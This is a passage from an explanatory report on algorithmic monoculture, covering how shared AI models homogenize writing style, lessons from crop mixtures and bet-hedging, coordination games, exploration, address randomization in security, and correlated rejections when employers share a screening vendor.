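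$$(1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda\,q$$

where $r_i$ is the style the writer prefers, $q$ is the assistant's style and $\lambda$ is the pressure to conform, for instance because editors reward standard prose.

If everyone uses the same assistant and faces the same pressure, the difference between two writers' final styles is $(1-\lambda)(r_i - r_j)$, because $q$ cancels. Suppose one writer prefers "don't" 80% of the time and another 20%. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 12. Retraining the assistant on what its users write changes $q$, and so the style everyone moves towards, but the gap stays at 12 points because $q$ still cancels.

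A personalized assistant learns partly from its own user, with weight $\rho$, and partly from the average of all users. Solving the model's equations for the point at which styles stop changing gives a final gap of

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda\rho}\,(r_i-r_j)$$

In the example, the gap is 20 points at $\rho = 0.5$, 43 points at $\rho = 0.9$ and the full 60 at $\rho = 1$. An assistant that learns half from its user preserves little more of the gap than a shared one does. Personalization preserves most of the gap only when the assistant learns almost entirely from one person, because a user who conforms to it is then conforming to their own style.

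Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how far to conform, and found that they can conform more than is best for the group. Each writer weighs the gain in clarity against their own wish to be distinctive, but ignores what their distinctiveness is worth to others. These results follow from assumed equations, which the researchers illustrated with simulated writers. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ or $\rho$ for a real assistant, and the mathematical model covers style, not beliefs.

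### Does the effect last?

In a March 2026 opinion paper, computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California made the much stronger claim that chatbots are standardizing how people speak, write and think (Grimmett, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*). The evidence is weaker for thinking than for writing. Showing an effect on thinking would require evidence that people still produce similar ideas after they stop using the AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of this in the few studies that looked for it, but they call the finding preliminary.

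Most of the experiments are also very short. Doshi and Hauser's participants wrote one story each, and Dong and Yakura's participants typically finished in 20 minutes. Over months, people might come to rely on the AI more, or they might tire of its style and avoid it. According to a summary of a *Nature* article in Briefly's *AI can 'same-ify' human expression*, writing in Reddit posts, news and academic preprints became less varied after ChatGPT's launch, but some writers kept a distinctive style.

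Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that an early loss of variety could lead to more new ideas later, because people can combine ideas from different fields more easily if AI puts them into similar language. He expects this only if people treat the AI's output as raw material and don't simply accept it, and he offers the argument as a prediction for others to test.

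## When does a mix of answers beat the best single answer?

For one person with one question, picking at random from several answers does no better on average than giving the single best answer. A group can still gain from getting different answers if its members face the same weather, catch the same diseases or crowd the same roads. The oldest evidence for this comes from farming.

### A shared part in American corn

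In 1970, most hybrid corn in the United States had Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a corn plant inherits it from its mother. To make hybrid seed, growers cross two lines and have to keep the mother plants from pollinating themselves. They used to do this by pulling off the tassels by hand, but plants with the Texas cytoplasm produce no working pollen, so growers could skip that job.

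Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had seldom done much damage in the United States before 1969, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*. Then a new race of the fungus appeared, and plants with the Texas cytoplasm were unusually susceptible to it. The 1970 epidemic destroyed 15% of the crop and cost $1.0 billion, according to Bruns's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (2017). *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) gives a similar estimate of about 16%, or roughly $8 billion in today's money.

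The hybrids differed in many genes but shared the same cytoplasm, and a field test in Wisconsin had already shown how much cytoplasm could matter. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *History No. 2 Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn csm T Visual* (2025) describes how two researchers, after seeing another leaf disease in their fields, planted corn lines that were genetically identical except for the cytoplasm. The lines with the Texas type were susceptible and the others were resistant. Rival AI products built on one base model similarly share that model, even if they differ in other ways.

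The loss was serious but far from total, and the epidemic lasted only one year. Seed companies were able to go back to ordinary cytoplasm quickly because scientists knew which cytoplasm was at fault and breeders still had lines without it.

### Alternating rows of rice

*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2000) reports the best-known test of crop mixtures, in which farmers in China's Yunnan Province planted mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999. A chapter in *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001) describes the design. The fields covered 812 hectares in the first year and 3,342 in the second. Farmers planted single rows of glutinous rice, which was highly susceptible to the fungal disease rice blast, between groups of four or six rows of a hybrid that mostly resisted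 it. At 15 sites in the first year and 30 in the second, the researchers compared the mixture with neighbouring plots of each variety alone.

Blast on the susceptible glutinous rice was 94% less severe in the mixtures, and that rice yielded 89% more. The hybrids benefited less, with blast 1–25% less severe in 1998 and 59% less severe on average in 1999. The mixtures produced 826 to 917 kilograms more rice per hectare than the hybrids alone. However, farmers added the glutinous rows without removing any hybrid rows, so part of this gain probably came from having more plants in the field.

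The varieties had to be planted close together. In an earlier trial, the researchers planted different varieties in adjacent fields, and the susceptible ones still got severe blast. The row pattern came from local farmers, some of whom had been interplanting the two kinds of rice since about 1983.

Mixtures slow an epidemic mainly because many spores land on plants they can't infect. Castro (2001), in *Cultivar Mixtures*, explains this with a formula for a field that contains only susceptible and immune plants. If $m$ is the share of susceptible plants and the fungus goes through $n$ cycles of infection, then

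$$\frac{\text{disease on susceptible plants in the mixture}}{\text{disease on the same plants grown alone}} = m^n$$

With half the plants immune, the ratio is 0.5 after one cycle and about 0.03 after five. The formula leaves out how the plants are arranged and how far spores travel.

Some of the benefit in Yunnan came from drier plants rather than immunity. The glutinous plants were 35 to 40 centimetres taller than the hybrids, and in later measurements cited by Castro, interplanting cut the number of mornings with 100% humidity from 20 to 2.2 and the share of glutinous leaf area covered by dew from 84% to 36%. A mix of AI models has no counterpart to this effect.

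Planting mixtures also reduced blast on a much larger scale, though by less. *Crop Diversity for Yield Increase* reports that Chinese farmers planted mixtures on 1.57 million hectares between 2000 and 2004, and that blast was 67% less severe in them than in single-variety fields.

Adding more varieties helps only up to a point. In wheat trials that Castro cites, mixtures of two varieties reduced a disease called stripe rust by 31% on average, mixtures of three by 42% and mixtures of four by 49%. The only mixture of five reduced it by 48%.

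A mixture may also encourage the fungus to evolve races that can attack several varieties at once. In the volume edited by Mew and colleagues, the plant pathologist Christopher Mundt wrote that neither mathematical models nor experiments had settled how serious this danger is. Farmers in Japan's Niigata Prefecture planted a mixture of closely related rice lines on 94,000 hectares in 2005, and managers monitored the fungus and changed the mixture in response, according to Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues (2022) in *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines*.

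Users usually get an assistant's wrong answer directly from the model, rather than from each other as plants catch blast, so the formula has only one cycle. If half the people who ask about overnight rice switched to a model that gets the question right, they would avoid the mistake, but the other half would be no safer. A mix of models could help more where people pass answers on, for instance by posting them online.

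### Hedging against bad years

Variety can also help when nothing spreads. In bet-hedging, organisms accept fewer offspring on average in return for less variation from year to year. Suppose a plant comes in two types, and wet and dry years are equally likely. The table shows the factor by which each population grows in a year, using invented numbers.

| | Wet year | Dry year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
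|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Type B | 0.2 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| Half of each | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.35 | 1.33 |

Type A has the best arithmetic mean, but a population of type A shrinks. One wet and one dry year together multiply it by $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, equivalent to $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ each year. After ten wet and ten dry years, 1,000 type A plants would leave about 6 descendants, while 1,000 plants in an even mix would leave about 285,000.

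The arithmetic mean is the right measure of expected population size, but it doesn't show how likely a population is to grow. The expected size of the type A population after 20 years is about 12,000 times its starting size, because a rare run of wet years would make it enormous. But the population shrinks unless at least 12 of the 20 years are wet, which has a probability of about 25%. The even mix grows in both kinds of year.

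The mix grows only if each generation splits into both types again. If type A plants had only type A offspring and type B plants only type B, both lines would shrink, and so would the total. But a single genetic type can maintain the mix if each of its seeds becomes A or B at random, which William Cooper and Robert Kaplan called "adaptive coin-flipping" in 1982. A seed that becomes A or B at random has 1.35 offspring on average, instead of the 1.6 it would have as type A, so randomizing looks like a mistake when each seed is judged separately. The lineage survives because its seeds don't all become the same type.

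Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo later used similar reasoning to explain why animals and people sometimes choose at random. If a fraction $f$ of the seeds become type A and a fraction $p$ of years are wet, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when $f$ maximizes

$$p\,\ln\big(3f + 0.2(1-f)\big) + (1-p)\,\ln\big(0.2f + 2(1-f)\big)$$

For $p = 0.5$, the best fraction is 0.52, so the even mix is very close to ideal. If seeds of the wrong type leave no offspring, the expression depends on $f$ only through $p \ln f + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$, which is largest at $f = p$. So if 70% of years are wet, 70% of the seeds should be the type that needs rain.

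Sampling at temperature 1 follows the same rule, since a calibrated model that assigns an answer a 70% probability gives it to about 70% of users. This lowers accuracy on ordinary questions, but it would be the best policy for a lineage that dies out if every member is wrong in the same year.

This kind of hedging helps only when everyone faces the same risk and gains and losses multiply over time. If each plant had independent weather, a large population of type A would multiply by about 1.6 every year, because the lucky plants would make up for the unlucky ones. If a farmer sold each harvest and started every year with the same amount of seed, the harvests would add up instead of multiplying. Over 20 years, type A would produce about 32 times the amount of seed planted each year, compared with 27 times for the even mix.

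The question about overnight rice meets only the first condition. Everyone who asks faces the same risk that the model is wrong, but one person's food poisoning doesn't affect the next person's. Misleading twice as many people makes about twice as many ill, so the best answer is the one that misleads the fewest people on average.

Advice about savings or crops can meet both conditions, but the model still shouldn't necessarily randomize. Suppose many farmers save their own seed and ask one model each year which type to plant. If the model picked type A or B at random for each farmer, their combined harvest would grow in the first year whatever the weather. But a typical farm would get the wrong type about half the time and shrink to 0.70 of its size each year, faster than if it had always planted type A. If the model instead told every farmer to plant half of each, every farm would grow by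 a factor of 1.33 a year. Chance is useful for seeds because a single seed can't be half of each type, but when the person asking can choose some of each, the best advice is a mix, and everyone can get the same advice.

### When good advice defeats itself

Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. Suppose 10,000 drivers leave a stadium and ask the same model for the fastest way home. The highway takes $20 + 4x$ minutes and the back road takes $30 + 4x$, where $x$ is the number of cars on that road, in thousands. The highway is faster when both are empty, so "take the highway" is correct for any one driver. If everyone follows that advice, the trip takes 60 minutes, while the empty back road would take 30.

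With 6,250 cars on the highway and 3,750 on the back road, both take 45 minutes, so nobody could save time by switching. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one can do better by changing only their own choice. In a mixed equilibrium, people choose at random. Here, each driver would take the highway with probability 0.625. The number on the highway would then usually be within 100 of 6,250, which changes the trip by less than half a minute.

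Sampling wouldn't automatically produce this split, because a model's probabilities depend on what it learned about the roads, not on how many other people are asking. If the model gave the highway a probability of 0.9, the highway would take 56 minutes and the back road 34. A navigation service that counts cars can do better without randomizing, by sending 6,250 drivers down one road and the rest down the other.

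In small groups, random choice is a much poorer substitute for assigned roles. The hawk–dove game, in which two players each decide whether to push ahead (hawk) or give way (dove), illustrates this. Think of two drivers who meet at a one-lane bridge. Each gets 1 if both give way and 0 if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, that driver gets $1+g$ and the other gets $1-l$. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) gives the probability of pushing ahead in the mixed equilibrium as

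$$\frac{g}{1+g-l}$$

When $g = l = 0.5$, each driver pushes ahead half the time, so both push ahead in a quarter of meetings, and each gets 0.75 on average. If a sign told one driver to go and the other to wait, they would get 1.5 and 0.5, an average of 1. Choosing at random is better than both pushing ahead but worse than a rule that distinguishes between the two drivers.

Identical players have no such rule unless someone supplies it. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018) makes this point about large groups whose members have no individual identity. The number of ways to assign roles grows exponentially with the size of the group, and choosing one requires coordination. In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues proved that if AI agents start out identical, learning while playing such games can take them only to the symmetric mixed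 equilibrium, which is often worse for all of them. Agents escape it only if the differences between them are large enough. Experiments, including some with language models playing repeated hawk–dove games, supported the theory.

Sometimes identical players don't randomize. In *Incentives and Coordination in Bottleneck Models* (2018), people have to pass through a bottleneck, and waiting in the queue carries a higher penalty than waiting elsewhere. If the penalty is up to twice as high, the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy is for all of them to join the queue at once. With 100 people and a penalty 1.5 times as high in the queue, the total penalty is 7,425, compared with 4,950 if they had appointments.

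### Can copies of a model avoid each other?

Someone who asks an assistant for a quiet beach wants an answer that other people don't get. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can give such answers in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. In November 2025, they asked 16 language models and 301 people to name something in each of 12 categories, such as a city, a color or a month. In one version of the task, any valid answer would do. In another, participants succeeded only if they matched an unknown partner's answer, and in a third, only if they gave a different one. The table shows how often two answers matched.

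| Who answered | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Copies of a model were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Performance varied widely between models. When trying to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time and copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B 93%.

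The models changed their answers to suit the task. In the number category, "1" made up 5.8% of their answers when any number would do and 78.8% when they were trying to match. When they were trying to differ, they usually mentioned picking something obscure in their written reasoning. That helps a model differ from a stranger, but a copy that reasons the same way may pick the same obscure answer.

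A player who chooses uniformly at random from $n$ options will match any opponent only $1/n$ of the time, or about 8% when the options are the 12 months. The models could produce many valid answers but didn't choose evenly among them. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list 100 valid answers and pick one at random, two copies matched only 12% of the time, though neither was told to avoid the other. Explicitly telling the models to randomize therefore helped more than giving them the goal of being different.

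Temperature mattered less. The lowest setting increased matching in all three versions of the task. The highest setting reduced it, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and copies trying to differ still matched more often than people did. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made little difference on average, though it helped models that don't reason before answering to avoid matching.

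All 16 models are now more than a year old. The models that reason before answering were better at giving different answers than the others, so newer ones may do better still. But the trade-off in the experiment applies to any model, because giving everyone the same answer helps people meet at the same café and hurts them when they are all looking for an empty one.

### Finding out what works

A shared source of advice can also stop a group from discovering a better option. Suppose an old treatment for a minor complaint works for 50% of people and a new one works for 60%, but nobody knows the second figure. A model recommends the new treatment until its observed success rate falls below 50%, then switches back to the old one permanently. If the first person gets no benefit, the model drops the better treatment immediately. The chance that it drops the treatment at some point is $0.4/0.6$,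 or two thirds.

If five groups each learned only from their own members, the chance that all five would drop the better treatment is $(2/3)^5$, or about 13%. In most cases, at least one group would keep using it and collect enough evidence to show that it works. Separation helps because one group's early bad luck doesn't influence the others.

Hedden and Raghavan studied a more general version, known as a multi-armed bandit problem. Each person chooses between two options with unknown success rates and takes whichever has done better so far. In the monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results, while in the polyculture, people see only those from their own group. The simulations ran for 1,000 choices, after which an observer who could see all the results tried to identify the better option. The observer failed more often under monoculture than under polyculture, and failures became less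 common as the number of groups increased. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that the polyculture always has the lower chance of failure if the process runs long enough.

The theorem concerns what the observer can learn, not how well people do in the meantime. A group that settles on the worse option keeps using it, and its members benefit from the other groups' discovery only if someone tells them. Hedden and Raghavan give two more reasons for caution. Google, Netflix and other large platforms already show some results they consider less promising, to learn about them. People also produce this information without such experiments if their tastes differ or some of them ignore the recommendation.

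One model can therefore explore without being split into several. In the treatment example, it could recommend the new treatment to 1,000 randomly chosen people out of a million, whatever the early results. That would be enough people to easily tell a 60% success rate from a 50% one. Hedden and Raghavan worry that deliberate exploration might conflict with users' interests, since nobody wants worse advice for the benefit of later users. When only one person at a time could choose each option, one system that pooled all the groups' starting information earned clearly more than separate groups did and identified the best options about as well.

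Ordinary sampling gives some users a less likely answer, but this works as exploration only if someone collects the results of following the advice and uses them to update the model. Otherwise, the users who received the less likely answer take a risk that nobody learns from.

### The same bug at different addresses

People also worry about monoculture in computer security, because an attack that works on one machine may work on every machine with the same software. In a common kind of attack, the attacker exploits a bug to overwrite part of a program's memory and make the program jump to a chosen location. The attacker has to know where the useful pieces of code are. If every copy of the program loads them at the same addresses, an attacker who finds the addresses on one machine knows them for all the others.

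Operating systems now defend against this with address space layout randomization, which loads parts of a program at random memory locations when it starts. If there are 65,536 possible positions and an attacker makes one guess on each of a million machines, the attack would succeed on about 15 of them instead of all million. On most of the others, the program would probably crash.

The program gives the same results wherever its code is in memory, so the user notices no difference. Randomizing the location changes only something the attacker needs to know, so it doesn't make the program less accurate the way random answers can. That makes it cheaper than writing several versions of the program, which Knight and Leveson found may share faults anyway.

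However, every machine still has the bug. An attacker who can make the program reveal one address can often work out the rest, and one who can keep trying may eventually guess correctly. Random layouts also don't protect against errors in a program's logic, such as accepting an empty password, because those errors don't depend on memory addresses.

Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider argued in 2009 that a software monoculture combined with automatic randomization can be a sensible defence. Everyone runs the same program, so its makers have only one version to study and repair, but attackers still face a different layout on each machine.

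### Where the comparison with crops fails

The faster a provider can correct a shared mistake, the less it gains by protecting some users from it in advance. Hedging helps plants because the next year's conditions are unpredictable and a plant can't change type partway through. A farmer who discovers in July that a corn variety is susceptible can't replace the plants already in the field either. But a company that discovers a mistake in its model can change the model or its instructions for all users at once, sometimes within hours. The same central control can also spread a new mistake to everyone just as quickly.

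The plants in a mixed rice field also differ in resistance. The hybrid had genes that the glutinous rice lacked, and those genes stopped the fungus that was attacking the plants around it. Random samples from one model don't add this kind of difference, because they all come from the same probabilities and share the same weaknesses. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, sampling delivers it to about 1,000 people in a million, and the other 999,000 or so get a wrong answer.

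## What happens when many institutions judge people with the same model?

When employers share a screening model, an error in it can cost an applicant every chance of a job. In their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues measure outcome homogenization by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if every decision-maker failed people independently. For $k$ employers with rejection rates $f_1, \dots, f_k$, this is

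$$H = \frac{\Pr[\text{all } k \text{ employers reject the same person}]}{f_1 f_2 \cdots f_k}$$

Suppose three employers consider the same 1,000 qualified applicants, and each wrongly rejects 200. If their errors were independent, $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of the applicants would get three rejections on average, which is 8 people. $H$ is the actual number of people with three rejections divided by this expected number. If 40 people get three rejections, $H$ is 5. If all three employers reject the same 200 people, $H$ is 25, and if nobody gets three rejections, it is 0. Each employer's error rate is 20% in every case, so testing the employers separately would not reveal the difference.

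The ratio can be large even when few people are affected. If each employer wrongly rejected the same 10 of the 1,000, $H$ would be 10,000. A high ratio can also come from either a shared flaw or a real difference between people. The two invented models with 20% error rates were both wrong on 6.25% of questions, compared with the 4% expected if their errors were independent. This gives an $H$ of 1.56, only because some questions were harder. Similarly, employers who judge independently will all reject a weak applicant more often than a strong one.

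### The first tests

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share parts fail the same people more often. In one experiment, they trained three models on US census records to predict, respectively, whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from separate random samples of the same size. Across three data sets and four kinds of model, sharing training records usually made the models err on the same people more often. Average error rates were nearly identical either way.

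In the census data, the effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1. An audit that compares only groups could therefore miss people whom every model misjudges.

Sharing a base model had mixed effects. For a task about photos of celebrities, the researchers trained some models from scratch and built others on CLIP, a model that had already learned from a large collection of web images. The models trained from scratch failed together more often, the opposite of what the researchers expected, possibly because those models had seen only the celebrity photos and all picked up the quirks of that collection. How developers adapted the base model also mattered. For both photos and text, models failed together more often when developers trained only a final layer than when they retrained the whole model.

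A year later, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues applied the same idea to commercial products. They used an existing audit that tested systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others on eleven data sets, with three competing systems per data set. The table shows four of the data sets, with $H$ calculated from the published error rates.

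| Task (data set) | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (AFNET) | 28%, 32%, 36% | 3.2% | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| Tone of a text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 2%, 3%, 8% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 |

On every data set, all three systems failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures is highest for spoken commands, where joint failures are rarest. Toups and colleagues did not correct for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model, or for a person, may be easy for another. Wrong labels in the data sets may also explain some of the joint failures.

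Improving one product did little for the people whom all three failed. When a system got better from one year to the next, cases that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but only 10% of those it did fix. Amazon's system for judging the tone of a text fixed 78 of these joint failures on one data set and created 78 new ones. Its error rate fell mostly because it improved on texts that its rivals already handled correctly.

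People also tend to be right or wrong on the same cases. Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with AI models on a set of skin images, measuring how much more often each group was right or wrong together than it would be if its members' errors were independent. The excess was larger for the dermatologists. However, only the models agreed more on images of darker skin than on images of lighter skin.

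### One vendor and 156 employers

Unlike these tests, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) followed real applicants from one employer to the next. It used records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

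Applicants play 12 or 16 games, including one that measures their appetite for risk by having them pop balloons, as Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained in Smith's *Q&A* (2026). For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 employees currently in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores every applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it didn't recommend 41.8% of applications. The study counts these as rejections, because a position received 2,404 applications on average and employers were unlikely to consider people the software hadn't recommended.

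The researchers found 42 models that served positions at more than one company. Someone who applied to two companies using the same model would get the same score twice, but few applicants did this. Applications were more commonly linked by reused game results. People could play only once every 330 days, and pymetrics used the same results for every application in that time. Someone who played badly once could be judged on that result for most of a year, even by employers with different models.

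Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, the researchers kept each position's rejection rate but imagined a different, randomly chosen applicant at each one. Rejection from every position, called systemic rejection, was more common than this estimate predicted, no matter how many positions people applied to.

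As a rough estimate, if every position rejected half its applicants independently, 6% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and 0.1% of those who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so independence would predict fewer than one systemic rejection among them, but there were about 20. The evidence for long runs of rejection comes from few people, since 84% of applicants applied only once. The evidence at four applications is much firmer, with 35,712 people.

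Combining a shared vendor's results across jobs can also hide a disadvantage to a group. US regulators may investigate a job if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most-selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Over all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which is within the limit. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants, and 25.9% of Black applicants' applications went to the positions that failed. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. These failures don't show in the combined rates because a group's high rates in some jobs can offset its low rates in others. About 60% of applicants hadn't reported their race, and failing the test doesn't by itself make a hiring practice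 illegal.

### Was the shared vendor the cause?

For comparison, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies probably used many different screening methods. The share of applicants who heard back from nobody was close to what would be expected if the companies decided independently. Among applicants who sent four applications, it was 28.9%, compared with an expected 33.3%. Among those who sent 15, it was 1.9%, compared with an expected 1.6%. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

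The two studies differ in their applicants as well as in the number of vendors, though. Kline and colleagues wrote their applications to be about equally appealing, and never sent quite the same one to several employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues therefore treated applications as coming from one person if they matched on details such as name, age group and club memberships. Real applicants differ from one another much more than these invented ones did, and some would do worse at most employers even if every employer judged them independently. Because the invented applicants were so similar, their results might have matched what independent decisions would produce even if the companies had shared a vendor.

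The researchers had no separate measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were, and Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. The study shows that applicants were rejected everywhere they applied more often than the positions' rejection rates predict, but not how much of that excess would have disappeared if the employers had used different vendors.

The study does rule out one explanation, that some people were unsuitable for every job. Because the models always give the same score to the same game results, the researchers could ask pymetrics how people would have done at positions they never applied to. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and got results for 939 of them on 495 models. Even the least successful of the 939 would have received recommendations from 52 models, about 11% of the total.

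Nobody applies to 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they collected the models that had judged anyone who had an application in common with that person, which raised the average number of models to choose from from 1.23 to 145. They then simulated applications by drawing models at random from that set. Systemic rejection first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. The people with the fewest recommendations account for much of the difference. If the person with 52 recommendations applied to 25 of the 495 at random, the chance of being rejected by all of them would be about 6%. A recommendation only gets an applicant to a human recruiter, so getting an interview would take even more applications.

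### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared model doesn't leave more people without work, because the number of jobs limits how many people can be hired. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and employers fill them all, ten people go without, whether the employers share one ranking or each use their own. If they share one and hire in turn, the first employer hires the top candidate and rejects the runner-up, whom the second employer then hires. Rejection by one employer doesn't mean rejection by all, since the best candidates leave the pool as they find work.

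Even when employers rank applicants separately, an applicant whom all 90 rank second can get no job if each employer has a different first choice. A shared model therefore changes who gets no job, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it is more likely than separate models to shut out a whole social group. Sharing a model would guarantee that a group was shut out if every available model ranked some group last, while using many models might not. But if no model did that, sharing one would guarantee that no group was shut out, while a mix of models could still shut one out by accident.

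They also consider whether the same people would go without jobs year after year. A good shared model would take account of new qualifications and recent work, so its ranking would change. Separate rankings can leave out the same person each year even when they change. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The first hires A and the second hires C, so B is out of work. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, the first hires C and the second hires A, and B is out of work again.

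This reply answers one worrying interpretation of the vendor study, that systemic rejection by pymetrics adds to unemployment. The study counts recommendations, and pymetrics can recommend any number of people, so less similar models could give more people at least one recommendation without taking any away from others. Hedden and Raghavan accept this for a fixed passing score, but point out that more passes don't create more jobs. If 58% of 2,404 applicants pass, an employer still has about 1,400 to choose from, and one more person in that group can get the job only if somebody else doesn't. The vendor study had no data on whom the employers hired, so it can't show whether systemic rejection changed anyone's chance of finding work.

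The reply doesn't settle whether the right people go without jobs, or for how long. The number of people out of work at any time can be the same whether many are out briefly or a few are out for years, and Bommasani, Bana and colleagues cite research on the damage long unemployment does to health and later earnings. Hedden and Raghavan expect rankings to change as people's records change, but game results that stay the same for 330 days are an exception. A fixed number of jobs also doesn't reduce the differences between racial groups at particular positions.

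The argument also depends on places being scarce. There is no limit on how many people a speech recogniser can understand, so when all three commercial systems fail to understand someone, no place opens up for anyone else.

### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

A shared model can change how good the hired candidates are, as well as who gets hired. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or a shared ranking that is somewhat more accurate.

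A small example shows how the more accurate ranking can lead to worse hires. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either of two firms, but neither firm knows which candidate is which. When a firm makes its own ranking, each pair of candidates in the wrong order halves the probability of that ranking, so the best candidate comes first 57% of the time. In the shared ranking, each such pair multiplies the probability by 0.46 instead of 0.5, so the best candidate comes first 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

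| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each hires better people by using the shared ranking, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then hires someone worth 6.18 on average, but the average would have been 6.21 if both had kept their own rankings.

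The loss falls on the firm that hires second. When both firms use the shared ranking, the second firm always gets the candidate ranked second, who is worth 5.00 on average in this example. When each firm uses its own ranking, the two rankings sometimes put different candidates first, and the second firm then gets its first choice. This raises its average to 5.27, even though its ranking is less accurate than the shared one. A firm that adopts the shared ranking also takes better candidates from its rival. If only the first firm switches to the shared ranking, the second firm's average falls from 5.27 to 5.15. Neither firm considers the harm to the other when it chooses a ranking.

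In this example, the trap exists only if the shared ranking puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does better with its own. Above it, the shared ranking is accurate enough to make up for the lack of a second, independent ranking, and both firms gain from sharing. Even at its worst, the trap reduces the value of the firms' hires by less than 1%.

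Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate shared ranking will create this trap if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate that a ranking puts first must be better on average than the one it puts second. A firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions always hold for the kind of ranking in the example, which statisticians call the Mallows model. They also hold when firms rank three candidates by true value plus normally distributed noise.

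Whether sharing a ranking does harm depends on the kind of error. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of rankings, the second firm does exactly as well with the runner-up from the first firm's ranking as with an independent ranking of its own, so sharing does no harm. With 15 candidates and a different noise distribution, the second firm can even do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

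The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were also modest. In one case with normally distributed noise, sharing a ranking lowered the total value of the two hires by about 4%. In a case with three firms, the average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The losses can be much larger if some workers cost more than they produce. In some of those cases, the firms would make a profit with separate rankings but a loss with a shared one.

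### Markets with many firms

The advantage of separate judgements can be much larger when many firms compete. Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* analyses a market in which each firm sees an applicant's true value plus noise. Under monoculture, all firms see the same noisy score, while under polyculture, each firm's noise is independent. Applicants prefer some firms to others, and firms fill all their jobs by making offers to every applicant who scores above a cutoff.

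If an applicant's true value is $v$, they get a job under monoculture when $v + X > P_{\text{mono}}$, where $X$ is the noise in the shared score and $P_{\text{mono}}$ is the cutoff. Under polyculture with $m$ firms, they need only one good score, so the condition is

$$v + \max(X_1, \dots, X_m) > P_{\text{poly}}$$

The cutoff is higher under polyculture, because people have more chances to reach it and the number of jobs is the same. Monoculture doesn't leave more people out of work in this market, because when firms share a score, the cutoff falls until all the jobs are full. The passing score of 0.5 at pymetrics doesn't automatically adjust this way.

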